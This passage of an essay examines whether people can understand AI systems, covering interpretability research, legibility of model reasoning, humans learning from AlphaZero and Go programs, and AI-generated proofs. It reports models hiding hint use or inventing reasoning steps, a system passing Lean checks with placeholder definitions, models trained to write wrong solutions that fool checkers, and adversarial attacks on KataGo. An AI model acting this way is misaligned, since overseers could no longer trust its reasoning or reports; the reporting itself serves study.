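Other explanations looked good but did poorly when tested. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for the units of an older model. Even the highest-scoring descriptions were often wrong about when a unit would be active, and they gave little information about what the unit did. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues extracted features from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. These features were about as easy to interpret, by a common automatic measure, as those of trained models. Being able to label a feature is therefore weak evidence that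 people understand anything about the model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a similar doubt about the kind of imitation network that Anthropic used. In a toy model whose procedure was known, the imitation gave the right outputs but turned a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. The usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this, and the paper has preliminary evidence of similar problems in real language models. Interventions such as swapping Texas for California offer some protection because they change the original model, but Anthropic's team can only do this for steps it has thought to check.

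People have misunderstood even small networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the method for modular addition "completely understandable", but notes that its mathematics is specific to that task. The paper proposed that networks use a more general version when they learn to combine the moves in any group, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on such shuffles and concluded that the networks used a different method, based on sorting the shuffles into classes.

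In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues set a stricter test by trying to turn each explanation into a proof that a network would get most answers right. The proof had to take fewer calculations than checking every answer. Neither earlier explanation led to a useful guarantee. With a fuller explanation of their own, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy, but for only 45% of the networks they had trained to combine shuffles of five cards.

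### How far researchers expect to get

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, lists what the field could not yet do. One basic problem is that nobody has a reliable way to divide a network into its real working parts.

Later that year one of the largest teams changed its goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that help with a particular safety problem and can be tested on it. Neel Nanda, who led both this team and the work on modular addition, gave an example in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic had studied how one of its models behaved when it recognised that it was being tested, and adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better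 than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because it makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. It points to recent work at OpenAI, where researchers trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, which left very few connections. They could then trace some simple skills, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, through a handful of units. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. People may therefore be able to build networks they can understand, with far more computation, and still be unable to understand the ones they already have.

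Both sides are judging what is practical, and the record so far supports Nanda's pessimism about reliably understanding the largest models soon enough to be useful.

### Reasoning in words

Since 2024, many language models have written out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were readable and described what the model was doing, reading it would be an easier way to follow the model than opening the network.

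The text is readable partly because models learn to write from people. Models also need the text for longer calculations, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can take before it must produce output. To continue the calculation, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, as Turing's clerk did.

However, this arrangement doesn't require the notes to be good English. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in 2025 by rewarding it for correct answers and a simple format, without first showing it examples of human-readable reasoning. It became very good at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained a later version to keep to one language, which made its answers slightly worse.

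In the same year Arun Jose examined the reasoning of 14 models. Most of those trained with this kind of reward, apart from Anthropic's, sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. This happened more on harder questions. When Jose made a model continue from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts helped it reach correct answers. But among several attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to be right. Some of the strange text may be a useful shorthand, and some may be clutter that training didn't penalize.

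A model's private shorthand can express familiar ideas. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" oddly in its reasoning. If it used such a word consistently, readers could learn its meaning from enough examples, as they learn slang. If the meaning kept shifting with the context, they would also have to look at the model's activations.

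Clear text can be misleading too. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a suggested answer to a problem it couldn't solve. The model worked backwards from that answer to invent an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time.

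### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have let models reason without putting each step into words. An ordinary model uses its last layer of activations to choose one token, which loses most of the detail. In late 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to take those activations directly as its next input. A person looking at the intermediate steps sees only lists of 768 numbers.

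The team tested the model on puzzles that require following a chain of made-up facts, such as "every wumpus is a yumpus", among many others that lead nowhere. It solved 97% of them, compared with 78% when it reasoned in words. On school mathematics problems, it solved 34%, compared with 43% in words.

To see what the lists of numbers contained, the researchers interrupted the model and made it continue in words. The model gave substantial probability to several different next facts, so a single list could apparently represent several lines of reasoning at once. The researchers compared this with breadth-first search, a standard method that explores every branch one step at a time. Although the model's reasoning could no longer be read as text, it resembled a procedure that computer science students learn in their first year.

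In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a larger model that runs the same group of layers many times before it writes a token. For some tokens, including numbers in arithmetic problems, the model's activations moved in loops over the repetitions. The team compared these loops with the circles in networks that do modular addition, but had not yet explained what the loops compute.

### Alien in kind, or only large?

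Lindsey and colleagues call AI a kind of intelligence "reminiscent of our own in some ways but entirely alien in others". The mechanisms they describe are unusual but fairly easy to put into words. They admit this is partly because they could only present the cases they had managed to explain.

If size is the only obstacle, researchers should be able to understand each part of a network once they isolate it, and each part they add to their explanation should make it better at predicting what the network does. The explanation might never become short. A network that relies on ten thousand separate heuristics would be like this, and people could work through them with computers, dividing up the work as mathematicians did to classify the finite simple groups.

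If a network used an alien procedure, researchers would find a small part of the network that they could run on its own, that gave correct answers in new cases and that the network depended on. They would still be unable to explain why it worked, and its size could not account for their failure. I know of no well-established example, but researchers were unlikely to find one because they have mostly studied tasks such as modular addition, which they chose because the mathematics was already familiar.

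A fairer test would use many small networks and count the failures. Eric Michaud and colleagues came close to this in 2024 when they trained networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and wrote a program to convert each network's method into ordinary computer code. The program succeeded for 32 networks. Its failure on the other 30 does not show that people could not understand them, and the tasks were again ones that people already knew how to solve.

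If researchers tried for years to understand a small network and failed, it might be because the network has no explanation that any mind could find. Their failure would then not count against the universality thesis. Another AI could help test this possibility. If it studied the network and could then say how to repair a damaged copy, or predict the effect of a change nobody had tried, the network would have an explanation that could be understood. Researchers would then have to find out whether the AI could teach it to them.

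## Can people learn what a machine discovered for itself?

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Oxford looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for ideas that do not show up in human games. They then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players. They released the study in 2023 and published a journal version in 2025.

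A person can copy a machine's move without understanding it. A player who only imitates can play the machine's move in positions they have already studied. A player with intuition can also find such moves in new positions, but can't say why they are good. A player with an explanation knows why a move is good, and so can tell which changes to the position would make it bad.

### Finding ideas in AlphaZero

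AlphaZero's network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then explores where the moves lead. For any position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut's team assumed that each choice reflected some idea and that the network's activations would encode it.

The team represented each idea by a concept vector, a set of weights that combines a layer's activations into one score for the position, as the probes for human chess concepts do. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred move and 2, 3 and 4 after a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would score the first position 5 and the second 3, so the second activation might represent the idea. The team required the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, or at least as low if the idea was something to prevent. From the vectors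 that met this condition, they chose one with small weights, most of them zero.

To check the method, the researchers also found vectors for familiar chess themes. When they strengthened a theme's vector inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so these vectors could affect its play.

To find new ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidates, which they filtered twice.

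The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The team used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, helped less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

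The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and worked out the basic patterns of activity in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector more accurately than the patterns from human games, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

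The filter measures novelty from games, so it could count an idea as new even if a grandmaster knows it well but rarely gets to play it because opponents avoid it.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, but no description of the concept in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

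The study gives the scores as percentages and doesn't say which player got which. The numbers of puzzles below follow from the percentages.

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, though one of them by only one puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If nothing had changed between the phases and every answer were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because answers from the same player or on the same concept aren't independent, and the team acknowledges that some puzzles were harder than others.

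The study also lacks a control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after seeing its lines for unrelated positions. The team made a comparison of this kind for the student network, but the 2023 version describes none for the grandmasters. Their scores may have risen because they had warmed up or because the second set was easier. They may also have noticed that AlphaZero's answers tended to be surprising and started looking for surprising moves, which would have raised their scores without their learning any particular concept.

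Their comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores are. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then moved it back to e3. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would give White something to attack with pawns of its own.

Schut and colleagues found a further reason in one continuation, where White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and does well because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn has not moved, the same sacrifice loses. Anyone who knows this can predict when the sacrifice will fail, which they couldn't do just by memorising the move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, and later solved two of four new ones.

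The scores can't distinguish a lucky or partial answer from real understanding. On another concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in the first phase but missed the queen move meant to follow it, then got a puzzle on the same concept wrong in the third phase. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, and got no credit.

The ideas were built from concepts every strong player knows, such as space, active pieces and king safety. AlphaZero combined them in ways that broke the usual rules of thumb. For example, it gave less weight to material and switched its attack from one side of the board to the other more readily. The study is therefore fair evidence that experts can learn unfamiliar uses of familiar concepts, but much weaker evidence that they could learn a concept with no familiar parts.

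The study can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn either. Many of the discarded vectors were probably familiar ideas, or accidents that fitted only one position. But the method would probably also have discarded any idea that took a long time to learn, and it would have missed any idea that a weighted sum of activations can't capture. Researchers looking for the limits of human learning would have to give grandmasters some of the concepts that the student network found hard.

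### What Go players learned

Go players have been learning from machines for ten years, in far larger numbers. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that had started from human games, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised nearly all the commentators. The engineers estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000 (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and lost the game.

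Players could nevertheless explain the move. AlphaGo had put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's on the fourth. Teachers advised against this because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the edge. AlphaGo gave up that territory for influence over the centre. People had always made such trades but had misjudged the value of this one. The estimate of one in 10,000 measures how unlikely people were to choose the move, not how hard it was to understand.

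Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals soon changed how they played in the corners, where most games begin. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They counted how often players used each standard pattern, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13% of the total for years, then rose to 37%. The most popular of the new patterns had hardly ever appeared before 2017 but soon reached 18.7%.

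Some of these changes have explanations simple enough for a club player to follow. Teachers used to consider invading an occupied corner early a bad trade, because the invader got a little territory while the opponent built a strong wall facing the rest of the board. The programs invade early but leave out two moves that people used to play automatically, so the wall keeps some weaknesses and the invader gets to move elsewhere sooner.

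Choi and colleagues found that the strongest tenth of professionals adopted the new patterns more than the weakest tenth. They suggest that because the programs don't explain their moves, it takes a very good player to work out what the moves are for. That is plausible, but the best players may instead spend more time memorising. Both explanations fit the fact that professionals now spend less time during a game on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation is less useful.

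### Did people get better, or just more like the machine?

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues tried to measure whether professional Go players had improved. They used a program to compare 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021 with the moves it would have chosen. If the program gave a player a 52% chance of winning after the move played and 55% after its own choice, the player had lost three percentage points.

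Scientific American reported that, by this measure, the quality of play stayed much the same for 66 years and began to rise after 2016 and 2017. Players' games also diverged from all earlier recorded games after fewer moves. Before AlphaGo, their new moves tended to be worse than familiar ones, and afterwards they tended to be better.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, however, argues from the same data in the post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that machines have had very little effect on how well people play. Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best* relays a different problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was not surprised that people who train with machines make more moves that machines rate highly.

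Russell's point is compatible with a real improvement, because the programs beat every human and a move they rate highly is usually a good one. But a copied move scores as well on this measure as one the player understood. The measure of novelty has a similar weakness, because a move copied from a program counts as new if no human has played it before.

An earlier analysis by Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim suggests that some players did more than copy. The researchers credited much of the improvement to Leela Zero, a free program that, unlike AlphaGo, let people see the sequences of moves behind its choices. These sequences don't give reasons in words, but a player can try another move and see how the program would punish it. In an online discussion of an essay by Henrik Karlsson, one strong amateur said that casual players often just look for the moves where their chances of winning dropped,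 while professionals such as Michael Redmond explore the alternatives in depth and relate them to positions they already know.

Michelle Kim interviewed leading Go players for MIT Technology Review in February 2026, and *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) includes the same interviews. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, spends his days with the program KataGo and says he constantly asks himself why it chose a move. One count found that his moves matched a program's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players, said that learning from the program was less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling, an intuition".

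Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that even the best players had not yet worked out the general principles behind the machines' moves. Kim Chae-young's gut feeling may resemble the thousands of patterns, or chunks, that chess masters store in memory and that help them see a good move before they can justify it. If her gut feeling works in positions she has never studied, it is more than imitation.

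Nam's verdict leaves two possibilities open. There may be general principles that nobody has found, or the programs may rely on so many small patterns and so much calculation that no short list of principles would account for their strength. Nicholas Tomlin, who has studied the Go concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, seems to expect the first. He thinks players have learned only a small part of what they could. Explanations of single moves, like those for move 37 and the early corner invasion, are compatible with either possibility.

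### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match in Seoul. He started each game with two stones already on the board, worth roughly 18 points. According to the Chinese-language 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns.

Shin lost the first game although a program at one point estimated his chance of winning at 99%. KataGo had played an opening move he didn't know how to answer, and he later lost the rest of his lead to a mistake in one corner. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he changed his approach in the second game, steering it into a long standard pattern that professionals had studied since AlphaGo made it popular. (Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo began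 the pattern.) More than 50 moves later, a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo fewer places to catch up.

Shin must have played much of that sequence from memory, which is imitation. But he could state a good reason for choosing it, because a simpler game benefits the player who is ahead. Then, at move 102, he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, though he had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting. He told reporters that he had checked the clock and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. He won by 4.5 points.

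Shin Jin-seo won the third game by 11.5 points after focusing on territory and avoiding complicated fights. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, credited the result to ten years of training with AI and told The Korea Times that without it, even three stones would have been too few. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and he thought its weakness was that it was "too perfect" and wouldn't take desperate risks when behind. Schut and colleagues noticed something similar in AlphaZero, which plays as if its opponent will find the best reply. A losing human often makes the position as confusing as possible and hopes for a mistake.

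Park may be right, but nobody ran the same match with a player from 2016. The closest comparison is with Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019. Kim quotes him in *Can't stop AI in Go* as saying that he lost to an AI even with two stones, and that he barely won when it had 20 seconds per move and he had unlimited time. Before the match, some experts thought Shin might need six stones. Shin himself said that he couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones and that an even game was impossible to win. Three games are enough to show that a person can use what he has learned against the machine, but not that he understands how it plays.

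### When the program misses what people can see

A person can sometimes learn an idea from one machine and use it to beat another. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo by attacking its ring of stones, a method he had learned from Tony Wang's attacking program. He also used it to beat Leela Zero, according to ZME Science's *ai humiliated the worlds go champions now humans are making a comeback*.

Pelrine had an explicit method to follow. In Go, a player captures connected stones by filling every empty point next to them. The attacker lets the program build a ring of stones, plays elsewhere, and gradually fills the points next to the ring until it can no longer escape. A good player who knows this can set up the trap in new positions and see when it won't work, for example because the ring can still connect to safe stones.

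People are less sure why the program misses the danger. One conjecture is that the network counts the empty points by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. On a ring, the information would travel all the way round and the network would count some points more than once, making the ring look safer than it is.

KataGo's developers have tried to fix the problem by training the program on positions that contain the trap. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Wang, Pelrine and others tested that defence and two more: repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. A person who understood the first trap would recognise many of these variations as the same idea. The programs had trained on a great many examples without learning a rule that covered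 them all.

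## What if a machine's proof is correct but nobody can follow it?

People can judge a Go program's strange move only by what happens next, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof and confirm that the conclusion follows even if nobody understands why. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of proofs of open problems, and mathematicians found some of them almost unreadable.

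### Long proofs with clear ideas

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. If some maps needed five colours, at least one of those maps would have the fewest countries. It couldn't contain a country with only three neighbours, because you could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken showed that such a map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Their computer then checked that a similar argument rules out every arrangement, so no map needs five colours.

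In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that you can't colour every whole number red or blue without making some triple like 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5², all one colour. You can avoid any such one-colour triple among the numbers up to 7,824, but not among those up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so no computer could try them all. Their program split the problem into about a million cases and followed the consequences of each. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is blue as well, 13 must be red. A case ends when some number would have to be both colours. The record of these steps filled 200 terabytes.

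A reader can understand both arguments without reading the cases. But nobody can say why the colouring first fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. Perhaps no explanation is shorter than the calculation, in which case no other mind could give a shorter one either.

*Even more on AI and math*, by a researcher whose open problem an AI solved, points out that a proof has two purposes, to make sure a statement is true and to give insight into why. Before computers, the two mostly went together, because the best way to be sure of a result was to understand it. The computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem made people uncomfortable because it gave them certainty with much less insight.

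### What a computer certifies

Some mathematicians didn't trust Appel and Haken's computer program either. In 2008 Georges Gonthier published a formal verification of the theorem, in which a computer checks the whole proof line by line. Many mathematicians now do this in a language called Lean. A proof in Lean begins with definitions and a statement of the theorem. Each later step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks this. Anyone who trusts the kernel and a few basic axioms doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, so Lean is useful for checking an AI's work.

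Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so Lean would accept a very short proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

According to *Automation Without Understanding*, one team used an automated system to translate a proof from May 2026 into Lean. The proof needed number theory that wasn't yet in Lean's library, so the system filled the gap with placeholder definitions that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team completed the translation only by assuming two deep theorems without proof.

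Until recently, few people bothered to write formal proofs. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) was therefore struck that OpenAI could publish the paper on a major new result and a formal proof of it on the same day.

### The Navier-Stokes manuscript

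The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

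In the proof, a smooth outside force stirs a fluid that starts at rest. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite. The official problem accepts an example with an outside force, but *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that the proof does not settle whether a flow can break down without one.

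NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 2,000 years to read it all. The proof itself is only 166 pages long, but experts struggled even with that. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans" and so far "doesn't teach us much".

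Few of them thought it was wrong, though. Gómez-Serrano said mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct because OpenAI's Lean code had passed the checks. They accepted the answer to one of the most famous questions in mathematics before they could explain it.

### A certificate for a different proof

A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two don't match.

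One difference is in a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof relies on, which reverses a differentiation. Bounding the answer requires bounds on the input's derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on). As stated in the paper, the lemma needs bounds on four more derivatives of the input than it controls in the answer, while the Lean version needs five more. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more. This may not matter to the theorem, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order. Elsewhere, the paper and the code split up an expression about pressure differently, apply different inequalities to it and reach different bounds.

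Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a much simpler example. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. An AI that must revise its proof until Lean accepts it will replace a faulty step if it can, and it may replace a sound step too.

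They also argue that translating ordinary language faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. Their claim is about all possible texts, so people can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as the three of them did.

Their paper does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, both could be correct, but Lean has certified only one. Someone could master all 166 pages and still need another reason to believe the argument, such as careful checking by other mathematicians.

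### The releases of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 372 open problems. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described the first reactions in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of an elementary error and amended several others whose mistakes had invalidated their results. It said it had formalised about 300 of the main results. One of Lee's senior colleagues found that a manuscript had solved one of his favourite problems, but it was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

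Three more results followed on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it for three dimensions in 2025, and OpenAI said its models had now proved it for any number of dimensions. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that this result follows from a proof of a broader conjecture about waves.

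Another result concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about problems like setting a panel of switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a certain position. The hypothesis says that, for the hardest lists, every extra switch multiplies the work of finding a setting that obeys all the rules by at least some fixed factor. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. OpenAI said its model had found a method whose work grows more slowly, and Anthropic has also announced a disproof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written proof, but still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams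 of MIT. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the reviewers had not yet reached a conclusion.

OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory exists, which is half of another million-dollar problem. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four known forces, but nobody had shown that its equations make complete mathematical sense. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied with the Lean version, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

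*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's next statement, shows how much work Lean had left for people. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a little too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang-Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stricter tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed.

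Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that the result solves half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he says that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence. Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations converges to something, without proving enough about what it converges to. The official problem also requires proof of further properties. Lean can't settle this because the disagreement is about what the problem asks for.

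### Is the writing to blame?

These proofs could be hard to follow because they are badly written, too long, or based on ideas foreign to people. If a proof is badly written, experts who rewrite it should find that it uses ordinary mathematics. If it is too long, they should be able to follow each part but need years for the whole. If its ideas are foreign, they should be able to check the steps but still be unable to say why the proof works, however carefully they rewrite it.

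Experts have already rewritten the Navier-Stokes proof. Before the end of September, Lei and Ren (2026) posted what they call a readable and accessible version of the first half, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, only a clearer account of OpenAI's.

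Their account makes the main idea fairly easy to state. The proof starts from a collapsing vortex that almost obeys the equations. In a ring around its centre, the equations require a flow of momentum that the vortex doesn't supply, so the proof adds rapid ripples, or pulses, to supply it. A ripple can carry momentum without changing the fluid's average speed. Suppose the fluid moves outwards at a speed of 1 whenever it is spinning 2 faster than average, and inwards at 1 whenever it is spinning 2 slower. Both changes average out to zero, but their product is always 2 (1 × 2 or −1 × −2), so the ripple keeps carrying spin outwards.

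The surrounding flow first strengthens each pulse, then the fluid's stickiness damps it, so the pulse stays in a small region and lasts only a short time. The pulses introduce new errors, which the proof reduces with a series of smaller corrections until what remains is smooth enough to count as the outside force.

Lei and Ren also changed the proof. They added a simpler model of the vortex's core to explain why that part works. OpenAI's version recalculates the pressure several times in each round of corrections, but Lei and Ren found that once was enough. Someone only copying the steps couldn't have known that. Their papers are recent and may contain mistakes, but they are good evidence that people can explain this proof.

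Other evidence also suggests that the writing was at fault. Gómez-Serrano complained that OpenAI's paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on similar problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and AI models wrote some of their drafts. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) reports that Buckmaster called some of these early drafts almost unreadable, although he knew the ideas behind them well.

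Training can make a model's solutions hard to follow even when the subject is simple. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on school mathematics problems and found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow. People with little time to judge these solutions made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a model that had less of this training. School problems don't require concepts that humans lack, so the difficulty must have come from how the model wrote its solutions.

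The team then tried rewarding solutions that a smaller model could check. They trained the smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and trained the larger model to write both correct solutions that would convince the smaller one and wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people also became better at judging the honest solutions. But the larger model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. People also became worse at spotting the deliberately wrong solutions, so a readable proof still needs checking.

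### Too many pages, or too many papers?

The Navier-Stokes proof was hard to follow partly because it was too short and left out what a reader needed. Lei and Ren's two-part explanation runs to about 280 pages, well over the original's 166, so length was probably not the main problem.

Mathematicians have also struggled to follow a correct proof by a human. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted three papers, about 70 pages in total, that proved the Poincaré conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. Other mathematicians took until 2006 to write full accounts, some several hundred pages long, so a few months of confusion over a machine's proof is normal by that standard.

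Length is a much better explanation for why the Yang-Mills proof is hard to follow. The written proof has 1,147 pages and the Lean version has about a million lines. It builds on techniques from Tadeusz Balaban's famously complicated programme of the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that if there had been ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, the machine did a great deal of work that people could have done but didn't. People might understand the proof as they understand the classification of the finite simple groups, by dividing it among specialists.

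The manuscripts of 6 October pose a different problem because there are so many of them. If each one took an expert a month to understand, the whole set would take 60 years of expert work, and OpenAI could publish another set long before anyone had finished. *Even more on AI and math* predicts that people will fail to understand many proofs simply because they don't have time to study them.

### Were any of the ideas foreign?

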